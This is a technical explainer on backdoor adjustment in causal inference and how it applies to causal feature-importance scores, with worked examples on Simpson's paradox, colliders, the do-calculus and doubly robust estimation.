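# Backdoor adjustment and its use in measuring feature importance

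## Observing a value, setting a value, and what feature importance means

Backdoor adjustment is a formula from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the consequences of actions. It uses observational data, meaning records of a system in which nobody intervened, to calculate the average outcome that would follow if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced it in the 1990s. It requires a diagram of which variables influence which, and measurements of enough variables to remove the distortion that common causes create. The name refers to paths in that diagram and is unrelated to "backdoors" in computer security, which are hidden triggers that attackers plant in software or AI models.

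Researchers usually use the formula to estimate the effect of a treatment or policy, but some in machine learning now also use it to measure how much a feature matters for a target. The target, Y, is the quantity they want to predict or explain, and the features are the other measured variables. Most importance scores describe associations in data, but their readers often want to know about causes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing association with causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings in their survey of such scores, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

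### Observing and setting

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the well-known example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise and fall together because both increase in hot weather. Days with high sales therefore tend to have more crime, but closing all the ice cream shops would reduce sales without affecting crime.

The expression for observing a value, E[Y | S = s], is the average of Y among the cases where S happens to equal s. Observing selects these cases without changing the system that produced them. The expression for setting a value, E[Y | do(S = s)], is the average Y would have if someone changed the system by fixing S at s in every case, cutting S off from its usual causes.

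An invented example shows how much observing a value can differ from setting it. Half of all days in a town are hot. Hot days average 10 crimes and cool days average 6, regardless of ice cream sales. Sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days, so 90% of high-sales days are hot, and E[Y | S = high] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The same arithmetic gives 6.4 for low-sales days. If the council hands out free cones every day, sales are always high, but half the days are still hot, so crime averages 8. It also averages 8 if the council closes the shops. The observed difference is 3.2 crimes a day, but the effect of setting sales is zero.

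A randomised trial physically carries out do(S = s). A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education or health insurance no longer influences who takes it. Outside a trial, using this notation requires assuming that the act of setting a value has no side effects, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain. For example, forcing a drug on someone with religious objections may affect recovery differently from merely assigning it, and a model of that situation would need to include the difference.

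### Causal graphs and the paths in them

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The town's graph has two arrows, temperature → sales and temperature → crime. A structural causal model adds an equation and a noise term for each variable: temperature = f₁(U₁), sales = f₂(temperature, U₂), crime = f₃(temperature, U₃). The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable. To represent do(sales = high), the analyst replaces the second equation with the constant "high" and leaves the others alone. This erases every arrow into sales, so sales no longer has any connection to crime. The replacement assumes that each equation describes a separate mechanism that keeps working when someone interferes with another. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this assumption autonomy.

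Structural equations describe influence in one direction only. If a disease x produces a symptom y according to y = βx + u, the equation can be solved for x, but Pearl warns in *Causal inference in statistics* that the rearranged version could be misread as a claim that the symptom influences the disease. Intervening on a variable can therefore affect only variables downstream of it. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob controls the gas, the gas feeds the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Forcing the flame to low changes how well the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob.

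The graph shows which variables respond to which but, unlike the equations, not how strongly. This is enough for backdoor adjustment, which estimates the strengths from the data.

An analyst can use a graph to work out which variables should be associated. A path is any series of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables along it and on which of them the analyst holds fixed (examines one value at a time). Three patterns cover all the cases.

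| Pattern | Name | M left alone | M held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → M → B | Chain (M is a mediator) | Open | Blocked |
| A ← M → B | Fork (M is a confounder) | Open | Blocked |
| A → M ← B | Collision (M is a collider) | Blocked | Open |

The grill example is a chain, in which the knob affects the flame and the flame affects the meat. Once we know the level of the flame, we learn nothing more about the meat from the position of the knob. The town example is a fork, in which heat affects both sales and crime. Among hot days alone, crime averages 10 whether sales are high or low.

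Colliders behave the opposite way, which Pearl illustrates with two independent coin tosses. If a witness reports at least one tail, three equally likely outcomes remain, and the first coin shows a tail in two of them. The first coin must be a tail if the second is a head, but has only a one-half chance of being a tail if the second is also a tail. Holding the common effect fixed has made its causes dependent. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a blog about Pearl's methods, calls this "explaining away", since the other cause becomes less likely once one cause accounts for the effect. Holding fixed a later consequence of the collider also opens the path.

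A path is blocked if any point on it is blocked. The tutorial has a path x – r – s – t – u – v – y on which arrows collide only at t, and t has an effect p. Measuring p opens the collision, so s and y become associated. Measuring r as well blocks the path between x and y, because r is an ordinary link. When the measured variables block every path between A and B, they "d-separate" the two (d for directional), and A and B are then independent within each group that shares the same values of those variables. A and B can also be independent without being d-separated, if two open paths cancel exactly.

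A backdoor path is a path from a variable to the target that starts with an arrow into the variable, as in sales ← temperature → crime. Setting sales removes the arrow from temperature to sales, but in observational data that arrow remains, and so does the association the path creates between sales and crime. Backdoor adjustment imitates this removal by holding fixed measured variables that block such paths, then averaging over their values.

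### What a known graph assumes

The method assumes that the graph is correct, and most of that assumption concerns what the graph leaves out. An arrow allows for an influence that may be tiny, but as Pearl points out, leaving an arrow out assumes that the influence is exactly zero. By convention, a double-headed arrow between two variables marks an unmeasured common cause, so a graph with no such arrows assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If the town had not measured temperature, a correct graph would show sales ↔ crime, and there would be no measured variable to adjust for.

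In *cc-Shapley*, a paper on causal importance scores, Martin and Haufe (2026) make the strong version of the assumption, that there are no hidden confounders and the noise terms are independent. They concede that the independence is typically an oversimplification. They also note that each variable has to mean the same thing throughout the data, which isn't true of the pixels of an image. Setting a variable also has to be a definite act. Wang and colleagues mention obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as a classic case where it isn't.

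Data can test a graph only in part. A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply that A and C are independent given B, so no independence test on observational data can tell them apart, even though setting A can affect C only in the first. We can still reject a graph as a whole if the data contradict an independence it implies. Pearl points out that more data makes results less sensitive to most statistical assumptions, but no less sensitive to wrong causal ones.

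### Importance in context and the Shapley value

Martin and Haufe start from a simple measure. Let X be the feature under study and S the context, the set of other features whose values the analyst already has. The importance of X in that context is

I_S(X) = E[Y | X, S] − E[Y | S],

the change in the expected target when X joins S. It takes a value for each combination of values of X and S, and the value may be negative. With an empty context it reduces to I_∅(X) = E[Y | X] − E[Y].

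On a hot day with high sales in the invented town, I_∅(sales) = 9.6 − 8 = 1.6. Sales add nothing once the temperature is known, so I_temperature(sales) = 10 − 10 = 0. For temperature, I_∅(temperature) = 10 − 8 = 2 and I_sales(temperature) = 10 − 9.6 = 0.4.

Looking at each feature alone would be simpler, but it misses features that work jointly. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let Y be their product. Knowing X₁ alone leaves the expected target at zero, so I_∅(X₁) = 0. Once X₂ is in the context, X₁ settles Y completely. (Martin and Haufe print this example with the values 0 and 1, for which it does not work: X₁ = 1 then raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2 without any help from X₂.)

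If the answer depends on the context, someone has to choose one. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, avoids the choice by averaging over all of them. With n features,

φ(X) = Σ_S w(S) · I_S(X), where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of features other than X, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. Suppose all n features are put in a random order, and the features before X are its context. The weight w(S) is the probability that this context is exactly S. This happens in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders, because the members of S can take any order before X and the remaining features any order after it. The weights add up to 1. With three features, the empty context and the context of both others each get 1/3, and each single-feature context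 gets 1/6.

With two features each context has probability one half:

φ(X₁) = ½ I_∅(X₁) + ½ I_{X₂}(X₁).

On the hot, high-sales day, ice cream sales get ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0 = 0.8 and temperature gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.4 = 1.2. These add up to 2, the gap between the 10 crimes expected on such a day and the overall average of 8. Shapley proved that only this formula always shares out the full gap while also treating interchangeable features alike, giving zero to a feature that never changes anything, and adding the values when two games are added together. The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

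### One word for several quantities

Ice cream has just received 40% of the credit for crime in a town where closing the shops would prevent none. The arithmetic is right. The score answers a question about observed sales, and the feature and its context can each be either observed or set:

- Both observed: E[Y | X, S] − E[Y | S]
- Feature observed, context set: E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]
- Feature set, context observed: E[Y | do(X), S] − E[Y | S]
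- Both set: E[Y | do(X, S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

In a mixed expression such as E[Y | X, do(S)], S is set first. The rest of the system responds, and Y is then averaged over the resulting cases that have the given value of X.

A feature's importance depends on whether its value is observed or set. With no context, high sales have an importance of 1.6 when observed and 0 when set. The same choice matters for the context. When sales are observed to be high, learning that the day is hot raises expected crime by only 0.4, because high sales were already evidence of heat. If the council has fixed sales at high, they provide no information about the weather, and learning that the day is hot raises expected crime by 2. An observed context can also contain a collider, which may give importance to a feature unrelated to the target.

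The target can also change, because many tools explain the output of a prediction program rather than the real Y. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to a version called "interventional", which fills in the features outside the context with draws from their overall distribution. This version intervenes on the program's inputs. A program that predicts the town's crime from sales alone would output 9.6 for high sales and 6.4 for low. A large score for sales describes that program correctly, but the council can't use it to decide what to do.

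Other scores measure prediction error over a whole population. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) separates marginal importance, which is how much a feature reduces error compared with predicting a constant, from conditional importance, which is how much it reduces error when added to all the other features. In squared error, ice cream sales have a marginal importance of 1.6² = 2.56 and a conditional importance of 0.

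Even a score of zero is ambiguous for this reason. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the quantity that goes into the formula. If that quantity is computed by setting ice cream sales, a zero means that the council can leave the shops alone, but sales may still be a good way to forecast crime for someone who doesn't know the temperature.

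## A drug that helps men and women but seems to harm patients overall

Closing the ice cream shops had no effect on crime, but more often the variable being set does have an effect, and a common cause hides its size or even its direction. Pearl illustrates this with an invented table in the primer he wrote with Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell. In the example, 700 patients were offered a new drug, and half chose to take it.

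| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

Men who took the drug recovered more often than men who didn't, and the same was true of women. But among all patients combined, those who took it recovered less often. A doctor who took these figures at face value would prescribe the drug only if they knew the patient's sex.

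Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces the idea to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899. Both papers described associations that vanish when groups are combined. Cohen and Nagel noted the full reversal in 1934.

The reversal comes from who took the drug. About 77% of the women took it but only 24% of the men, and women recovered less often than men whether or not they took it. Of the 350 patients who took the drug, 263 were women, and of the 350 who didn't, 270 were men, so the bottom row of the table largely compares women with men.

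### Working out the effect by hand

Let S be the drug, Y recovery and W sex. The graph has three arrows: sex → drug, sex → recovery and drug → recovery. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) are men and 343 (49%) are women. If all of them took the drug, we would expect 93% of the men and 73% of the women to recover, and we can do the same sum for the case where nobody takes it:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832

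P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782

The effect is 0.050, or five extra recoveries per 100 patients, which matches the answer in *The Effects of Interventions*. That chapter uses rounded percentages. The raw counts give adjusted recovery rates of 0.8325 with the drug and 0.7789 without it, a difference of 0.054. With real patients, this estimate would have a standard error of about 0.034, so 700 patients would be too few to rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect.

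### Why the calculation works

Write Pₘ for probabilities in the system after someone has set the drug (m for "manipulated"). Setting the drug erases the arrow from sex to drug and leaves two quantities as they were:

- Pₘ(w) = P(w). Giving everyone the drug doesn't change how many patients are men.
- Pₘ(y | s, w) = P(y | s, w). Recovery depends on the drug and on sex through the same equation as before, however a patient came to take the drug.

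The proof takes four lines:

1. P(y | do(s)) = Pₘ(y | s), by the definition of setting.
2. = Σ_w Pₘ(y | s, w) Pₘ(w | s), which splits the patients by sex and averages over the groups.
3. = Σ_w Pₘ(y | s, w) Pₘ(w), because sex and the drug are independent once the arrow between them has gone.
4. = Σ_w P(y | s, w) P(w), because of the two equalities above.

The last line is the adjustment formula. It contains no "do", so an analyst can calculate it from observational data. For a numerical target, the same steps give E[Y | do(s)] = Σ_w E[Y | s, w] P(w).

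Ordinary conditioning also averages over the two sexes, but with different weights:

P(y | s) = Σ_w P(y | s, w) P(w | s)

The weight P(w | s) is the share of men or women among the patients who had that treatment. Men are 25% of the drug takers, which gives 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 = 0.78. They are 77% of the other patients, which gives 0.867 × 0.771 + 0.688 × 0.229 = 0.83. These are the totals in the bottom row. The adjustment formula uses 51% men in both calculations, so the mix of men and women can't cause the difference between its two results.

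In a randomised trial, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so P(w | s) equals P(w), apart from chance differences, and the two formulas agree. The derivation therefore proves that a randomised trial measures the effect of setting the drug. Without randomisation, the adjustment formula requires every group to include some patients who took the drug and some who didn't. This requirement is called overlap, and it matters in the job-training case.

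Both do-probabilities use the same weights, so a drug that raises recovery among men and among women must also raise it overall. Pearl calls this the "sure-thing" theorem, and it requires only that the action not change the relative sizes of the groups. He argues that the reversal seems paradoxical because people read the table causally, and they are right that no drug could help both sexes and harm the population.

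### From the g-formula to the backdoor criterion

A second derivation of the same formula predates Pearl's work on it. A causal graph lets us write the joint probability of all the variables as the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the drug, this is P(w) × P(s | w) × P(y | s, w). When we set who takes the drug, sex no longer influences it, so we remove P(s | w). Summing the product of the remaining factors over men and women gives Σ_w P(y | s, w) P(w).

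The epidemiologist James Robins published a formula of this kind in 1986 as the G-computation formula, now usually called the g-formula. It also covers actions that set several variables at once, by removing one factor for each variable. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, credits Robins and notes that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had an equivalent theorem in 1993. The idea of representing an intervention by deleting an equation goes back to Strotz and Wold in 1960.

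The g-formula implies that adjusting for all the direct causes of S always gives the right answer, but some of those causes are often unmeasured. In another example from *The Effects of Interventions*, socioeconomic status affects both a patient's weight and the choice to take a drug, and weight affects recovery. The study recorded weight but not socioeconomic status, the direct cause the rule requires.

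Pearl published a solution in 1993, and the 1995 paper restated it together with much of the theory around it. A set of measured variables W satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of S on Y if

- no variable in W is a descendant of S, meaning a variable that S affects directly or through others, and
- W blocks every path between S and Y that has an arrow into S.

If both conditions hold, the adjustment formula with W gives the effect of setting S. Pearl chose the name because such paths can be seen as entering S "through the back door". In the example, the only backdoor path is drug ← socioeconomic status → weight → recovery. Weight blocks this path and the drug doesn't affect weight, so the study can adjust for weight even though socioeconomic status is missing.

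### The criterion on four graphs

Each graph in this table also has an arrow S → Y, which carries the effect we want to measure.

| Role of W | Other arrows | Should we adjust for W? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | S ← W → Y | Yes |
| Mediator | S → W → Y | No |
| Collider | S → W ← Y | No |
| Pre-treatment collider | S ← A → W ← B → Y | No |

In the 700-patient table, sex is a confounder. The drug doesn't affect sex, and adjusting for sex blocks the only backdoor path, drug ← sex → recovery.

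The primer reuses the same numbers to illustrate a mediator. The drug and no-drug columns swap headings, so 289 of 350 drug takers recovered, compared with 273 of 350 others. The men's row now holds patients whose blood pressure was low at the end of the study, and the women's row holds those whose blood pressure was high. The drug helps by lowering blood pressure but is also toxic. Among drug takers, 77% ended the study with low blood pressure, compared with 25% of the others.

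No arrow points into the drug in this graph, so there are no backdoor paths and the empty set satisfies the criterion. The effect is the difference between the totals, +0.046. Adjusting for blood pressure would give −0.054, the opposite of the answer for sex, because comparing patients with equal blood pressure removes the drug's benefit and leaves its toxicity.

Adjusting for a collider can create an apparent effect where none exists. Imagine that 200 of 400 patients take a useless drug, and that half of each group recovers. The clinic then records who returns for a check-up. Among drug takers, 90% of those still ill and 60% of those who have recovered return. Among the others, 40% of those still ill and 10% of those who have recovered return. Of the patients who return, 60 of 150 drug takers have recovered (40%), compared with 10 of 50 others (20%). Among patients who stay away, the recovery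 rates are 80% and 60%. Adjusting for the check-up would therefore give the drug an apparent effect of +0.20. Untreated patients who return probably do so because they are still ill, which makes the untreated group look worse. The check-up is a descendant of the drug, so the backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for it.

Adjusting only for things that happened before treatment isn't always safe, though analysts sometimes do this to avoid such mistakes. In a story from the primer, a trial assigns half its patients to a drug at random. The day before treatment, a nurse hands out lollipops, mostly to patients in the ward that will get the drug, and to those who seem depressed. Lollipops have no effect on recovery, but depression is a sign of risk factors that do. If depression stands for those risk factors, the path is drug ← ward → lollipop ← depression → recovery. Adjusting for lollipops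 opens this path, which is otherwise blocked at the lollipop.

In this invented example, half the patients in each ward are depressed. In the drug ward, 90% of depressed patients and 60% of the others get a lollipop. In the other ward, 40% of depressed patients and 10% of the others get one. The drug lowers the recovery rate from 40% to 35% among depressed patients and from 80% to 75% among the others, so its effect is −0.05.

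| | Depressed, drug | Depressed, no drug | Recovered, drug | Recovered, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lollipop | 60% | 80% | 51% | 48% |
| No lollipop | 20% | 40% | 67% | 64% |

The drug now looks helpful in both groups, and adjusting for lollipops gives +0.03. Adjusting for nothing gives the correct −0.05, as does adjusting for lollipops and depression together. (The primer has the reversal the other way round, with a helpful drug that looks harmful in both groups. That is impossible in this story, because untreated patients with lollipops would have to recover more often than untreated patients without them, and the nurse favoured the depressed.)

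Whether to adjust for W depends on which paths the adjustment opens or blocks, not on timing, as Pearl emphasises. Sometimes the analyst must even adjust for a collider. Suppose W lies on the path S ← A → W ← B → Y, as above, but also directly causes both S and Y. Adjusting for W blocks S ← W → Y but opens the path through A and B, so the analyst must also adjust for A, B or both.

Nobody can tell from the data alone which graph is right, because, as Pearl points out, the confounder, mediator and pre-treatment collider graphs can all produce exactly the same data, including any Simpson reversal. Two analysts with the same table but different graphs can therefore reason correctly from their assumptions and reach opposite conclusions. Pearl suggests testing the criterion by simulation. One person builds a model that produces a reversal and tells another only the story behind it. The second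 person draws the graph and chooses the combined or the separate figures. A simulated randomised trial then shows whether that choice was right.

### Deriving the formula from the do-calculus

The four-line proof above adjusts for sex, the only direct cause of taking the drug. To prove that adjusting for any set that satisfies the backdoor criterion also works, we can use the do-calculus, which Pearl introduced in the 1995 paper. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". Rule 1 lets us drop irrelevant observations, but the proof uses only Rules 2 and 3.

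- **Rule 2** allows us to replace setting a variable with observing it. Erase the arrows that leave the variable. If the variables we hold fixed then block every remaining path to the target, the two operations give the same answer, because no association is left that isn't an effect of the variable.
- **Rule 3** allows us to drop the setting of a variable altogether. Erase the arrows that enter the variable. If the variables we hold fixed then block every remaining path to the target, setting the variable makes no difference to the target. (If the variable influences something we are holding fixed, the arrows into it stay.)

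If the expression already sets some other variable, we also erase the arrows into that one before applying either rule.

We start by splitting the effect into groups, which is always allowed:

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_w P(y | do(s), w) P(w | do(s))

Rule 3 lets us replace P(w | do(s)) with P(w). Once we erase the arrows into S, every path from S to W starts with an arrow out of S. If all the arrows on a path point towards W, then W is a descendant of S, which the backdoor criterion rules out. Every other path contains a collider, which blocks it, so S and W are independent in this graph.

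Rule 2 turns P(y | do(s), w) into P(y | s, w), because once we erase the arrows out of S, only the backdoor paths to Y remain, and W blocks all of them. Substituting both results into the sum gives Σ_w P(y | s, w) P(w).

Each half of the criterion justifies one step of the proof. In the blood-pressure example, Rule 3 fails because setting the drug changes how many patients have low blood pressure. In the lollipop example, Rule 3 holds but Rule 2 fails because holding the lollipop fixed opens a backdoor path.

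*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) derives the same theorem more simply. It adds a variable for each possible intervention, which records whether anyone intervenes and, if so, what value they set. The three rules then follow directly from the definition of conditional independence.

### Valid sets that the criterion misses

The backdoor criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because some adjustment sets fail it and still give the right answer. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, describe a drug study that also recorded long-term alcohol abuse, without recording whether it began before or after the drug. If the drinking came first, it may have affected both the outcome and whether the patient took the drug, so the analyst should adjust for it. If it came after the drug, it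 had no time to affect the outcome, and it fails the criterion because it is a descendant of the drug.

Adjusting for drinking does no harm in the second case. Once we know whether the patient took the drug, drinking carries no further information about the outcome, so P(y | s, w) = P(y | s) and the formula reduces to P(y | s), which is correct. An analyst who can't establish the order can therefore adjust for drinking.

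Shpitser and colleagues replaced the two conditions with a pair that captures every valid set. For a single variable S, a set W satisfies their adjustment criterion if

- W contains no variable that lies on a causal path from S to Y (a path whose arrows all point from S towards Y), apart from S itself, and no descendant of such a variable, and
- W blocks every other path between S and Y.

Blood pressure fails the criterion because it lies on a causal path. The check-up fails because it is a descendant of recovery, the end of that path. Later drinking passes because it is a side branch that doesn't lead to the outcome. The criterion is provably complete, meaning that if a set fails it, the formula gives a wrong answer for at least one model with that graph. In a particular model, the errors might still cancel.

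The older criterion is almost as useful in practice. Shpitser and colleagues also showed that removing the descendants of S from any valid set leaves a set that satisfies the backdoor criterion. So an analyst who searches only for backdoor sets will find one whenever any valid set exists.

Their result also connects graphs with conditional ignorability, an assumption many statisticians make without drawing a graph. The assumption is that among patients with the same W, whether someone took the drug is unrelated to how that person would fare with it or without it. For a given graph, adjusting for W is correct in every model exactly when this assumption holds in every model, so statisticians who don't draw a graph still need the assumption.

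### Choosing among valid sets

All valid sets give the same answer with unlimited data, because the effect of setting S doesn't depend on which set the analyst chooses. If the weight study had also measured socioeconomic status, the researchers could have adjusted for either variable, and a clear disagreement between the two answers would have been evidence against the graph. With limited data, the choice of set affects how precise the estimate is.

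The simplest case is a linear model with normally distributed noise, fitted by ordinary least squares. *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models* (2025) gives the large-sample variance for an adjustment set W, which for n cases amounts to

variance of the estimated effect ≈ (1/n) × Var(Y | S, W) / Var(S | W)

The numerator is the variation in the target that S and W leave unexplained, and the denominator is the variation in S that W leaves unexplained. A good adjustment set therefore predicts the target well and S poorly.

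Suppose adjusting for the confounders alone leaves a variance of 4 in the target and 1 in S, a ratio of 4. Adding a variable that affects only the target and explains three quarters of its remaining variance reduces the ratio to 1 and halves the standard error. Adding one that affects only S and explains three quarters of its remaining variance raises the ratio to 16 and doubles the standard error. Both enlarged sets are valid, but the second would need 16 times as many cases to match the precision of the first.

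For linear models, *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) defines an adjustment set that gives the smallest large-sample variance of any valid set and can be found from the graph alone. It consists of the direct causes of the target and of any mediators, excluding S, the mediators and anything they affect. In the weight study, this set is weight alone. Socioeconomic status would be a worse choice because it is closer to the drug and further from recovery in the graph. *On Efficient Adjustment in Causal Graphs* (2020) describes the optimal set more simply, as the target's direct causes other than S in a graph redrawn without the variables that adjustment must avoid.

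*Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation* (2019) extends the idea to models that need not be linear. For analysts who want to measure as little as possible, it also shows that there is a best set among the minimal ones, which become invalid if any variable is removed. This best minimal set is always contained in the optimal set.

A different strategy requires less knowledge of the graph. Shpitser and colleagues proved that if any valid set exists, we can adjust for every direct or indirect cause of S or Y except those on the causal paths between them, provided all of these causes are measured. They recommend this partly because the set often includes independent causes of the target, which improve precision. But it also includes causes that affect only S, which reduce precision according to the variance formula.

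All the optimality results assume plenty of data. Noda and Isozaki (2025), in *Practically Effective Adjustment Variable Selection in Causal Inference*, give an example of what can go wrong without it. Of 301 records, 101 have W = 0, but only one of those has S = 0, and in that record Y = 0. The estimate of P(Y = 1 | S = 0, W = 0) is therefore zero, and the adjustment formula gives it a weight of 101/301, about a third. If the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, that single record lowers the estimate of P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0)) by 0.20 to 0.27.

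They propose listing the minimal backdoor sets and choosing the one least associated with S in the data, which makes nearly empty groups less likely. They designed the method for categorical variables, which the results for linear models don't cover. But it ignores how well each set predicts the target, which is the other part of the variance formula. *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models* also considers sets that aren't valid. With few cases, leaving out a weak confounder may reduce random error by more than the small bias it introduces.

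### When no set is valid

Sometimes the confounder is unmeasured and no other variable blocks the path, but the effect may still be calculable. Suppose a hidden gene affects both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. In the primer's deliberately unrealistic data on 800,000 people, half of them smokers, 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have cancer. Smoking → tar has no confounder, and the data show tar in 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. For tar → cancer we can adjust for smoking, which gives a cancer risk of 55% with tar and 50% without. Chaining the two steps gives 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475 for smoking and 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025 for not smoking. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points, the figure that Khamseh (2024), in *Methods for Causal Inference*, also reports. With M for the mediator,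 this is the front-door formula from Pearl's 1995 paper:

P(y | do(s)) = Σ_m P(m | s) Σ_s′ P(y | m, s′) P(s′)

According to *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012), the backdoor and front-door criteria both follow from the three rules of the do-calculus. The rules also handle graphs that fit neither criterion. In the opening example of the 1995 paper, farmers decide which fields to fumigate against eelworms, based partly on last year's infestation, which was not measured. No adjustment set is valid, but three measurements of the eelworm population during the season are enough to calculate fumigation's effect on the oat crop.

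For any graph with hidden common causes, the ID (identification) algorithm determines whether such a formula exists. It divides the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden causes and tries to calculate each group's part of the answer from the observational data. If it fails, no method can succeed without further assumptions or data, because two models with that graph can produce the same observational data but different effects. This happens with smoking and cancer when a hidden gene influences both and tar isn't measured. Shpitser and Pearl, and separately Huang and Valtorta, proved in 2006 that the do-calculus is complete for this problem, meaning its rules can derive every effect that the graph and the full observational data determine.

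That guarantee doesn't extend to datasets that each cover only some of the variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, construct a graph with four measured variables and three datasets, each covering two of those variables. The graph and datasets together determine the joint distribution of another pair, but no sequence of do-calculus rules and ordinary probability steps can derive it.

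## A job-training programme: adjusted estimates checked against an experiment

The 700 patients fell into two groups, men and women, and each had enough people with and without the drug to compare. Few real studies are that simple. Ten variables with only two values each make 1,024 groups, most of which would be empty or nearly so in a study of a few hundred people. Analysts therefore fit models that predict outcomes in the sparse groups from outcomes in similar ones. An adjusted estimate can then be wrong because of a hidden confounder or, even when the adjustment set is valid, because of a bad model. Researchers can measure the total error when a randomised experiment covers the same treatment.

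### Three ways to estimate the formula

Let S be 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The most direct method is to fit a regression m(s, w) that predicts the target from S and W. The analyst uses it to predict each of the n people's outcomes twice, with S = 1 and with S = 0, and averages the differences:

(1/n) Σᵢ [m(1, Wᵢ) − m(0, Wᵢ)]

This works if m is close to the true average E[Y | s, w] everywhere the formula uses it.

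Weighting requires a model of who gets treated instead of a model of the target. The propensity score, e(w) = P(S = 1 | W = w), is the probability of treatment for people with a given W. Each person's outcome counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment that person actually had:

(1/n) Σᵢ [SᵢYᵢ / e(Wᵢ) − (1 − Sᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − e(Wᵢ))]

In the drug table, 87 of the 357 men took the drug, so each man who took it stands for 357/87 = 4.10 men. Of the 343 women, 263 took it, so each stands for 343/263 = 1.30 women. The 81 men and 192 women who recovered on the drug then count as 332.4 and 250.4 recoveries. Together these make up 83.25% of the 700 patients, which matches the adjusted rate from the raw counts. Weighting gives the correct adjusted rate if the propensity scores are right.

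The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses weighting to correct its errors:

(1/n) Σᵢ [m(1, Wᵢ) − m(0, Wᵢ) + Sᵢ(Yᵢ − m(1, Wᵢ)) / e(Wᵢ) − (1 − Sᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(0, Wᵢ)) / (1 − e(Wᵢ))]

With enough data, the doubly robust estimate is correct if either the regression or the weights are correct. Suppose the regression leaves out sex and predicts a recovery rate of 0.78 for everyone on the drug. The actual rate is 0.151 higher than this for men and 0.050 lower for women. Correct weights count men as 51% of patients and women as 49%, so the average error is 0.51 × 0.151 − 0.49 × 0.050 = 0.0525. Adding this to 0.78 gives the correct rate of 0.8325. If instead the regression is correct and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero within each sex, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

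### Double machine learning

With many variables, analysts often use machine learning to fit both models. It can pick up complicated patterns but tends to make small systematic errors. The doubly robust formula multiplies the two models' errors together. If a group's true average outcome under treatment is μ and its true propensity score is e, and the analyst estimates them as m and ê, the error in that group's average is (m − μ)(1 − e/ê). For example, if the regression overestimates earnings by $500 and the estimated score is 0.50 when the true score is 0.45, the error is $500 × 0.1 = $50, compared with $500 for the regression alone.

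Statisticians call this insensitivity to small mistakes Neyman orthogonality. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) applies double machine learning to average treatment effects. The method combines orthogonality with cross-fitting, in which the analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, calculates the terms of the formula for the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Without cross-fitting, a model that has partly memorised its data would have errors that look too small, and the correction would miss some of the bias.

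A simulation in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) shows the separate effects of the doubly robust formula and cross-fitting. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average bias was 595 for regression and 756 for weighting, both with cross-fitting. It was 142 for the doubly robust formula without cross-fitting and 47 with it. The 95% confidence intervals from the doubly robust formula with cross-fitting contained the true effect 94.5% of the time, compared with 83% for regression. The customer-retention case uses the same approach for Shapley values. Neither the formula nor cross-fitting helps if W leaves out a confounder, because the outcome and treatment models then estimate the wrong quantities, however accurately.

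### What happens without overlap

All three estimators need overlap, meaning that the propensity score must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every W. Estimating the treatment's effect only on the people who received it just requires the score to be below 1. Each treated person needs untreated counterparts, but untreated people who resemble nobody in the treated group don't matter.

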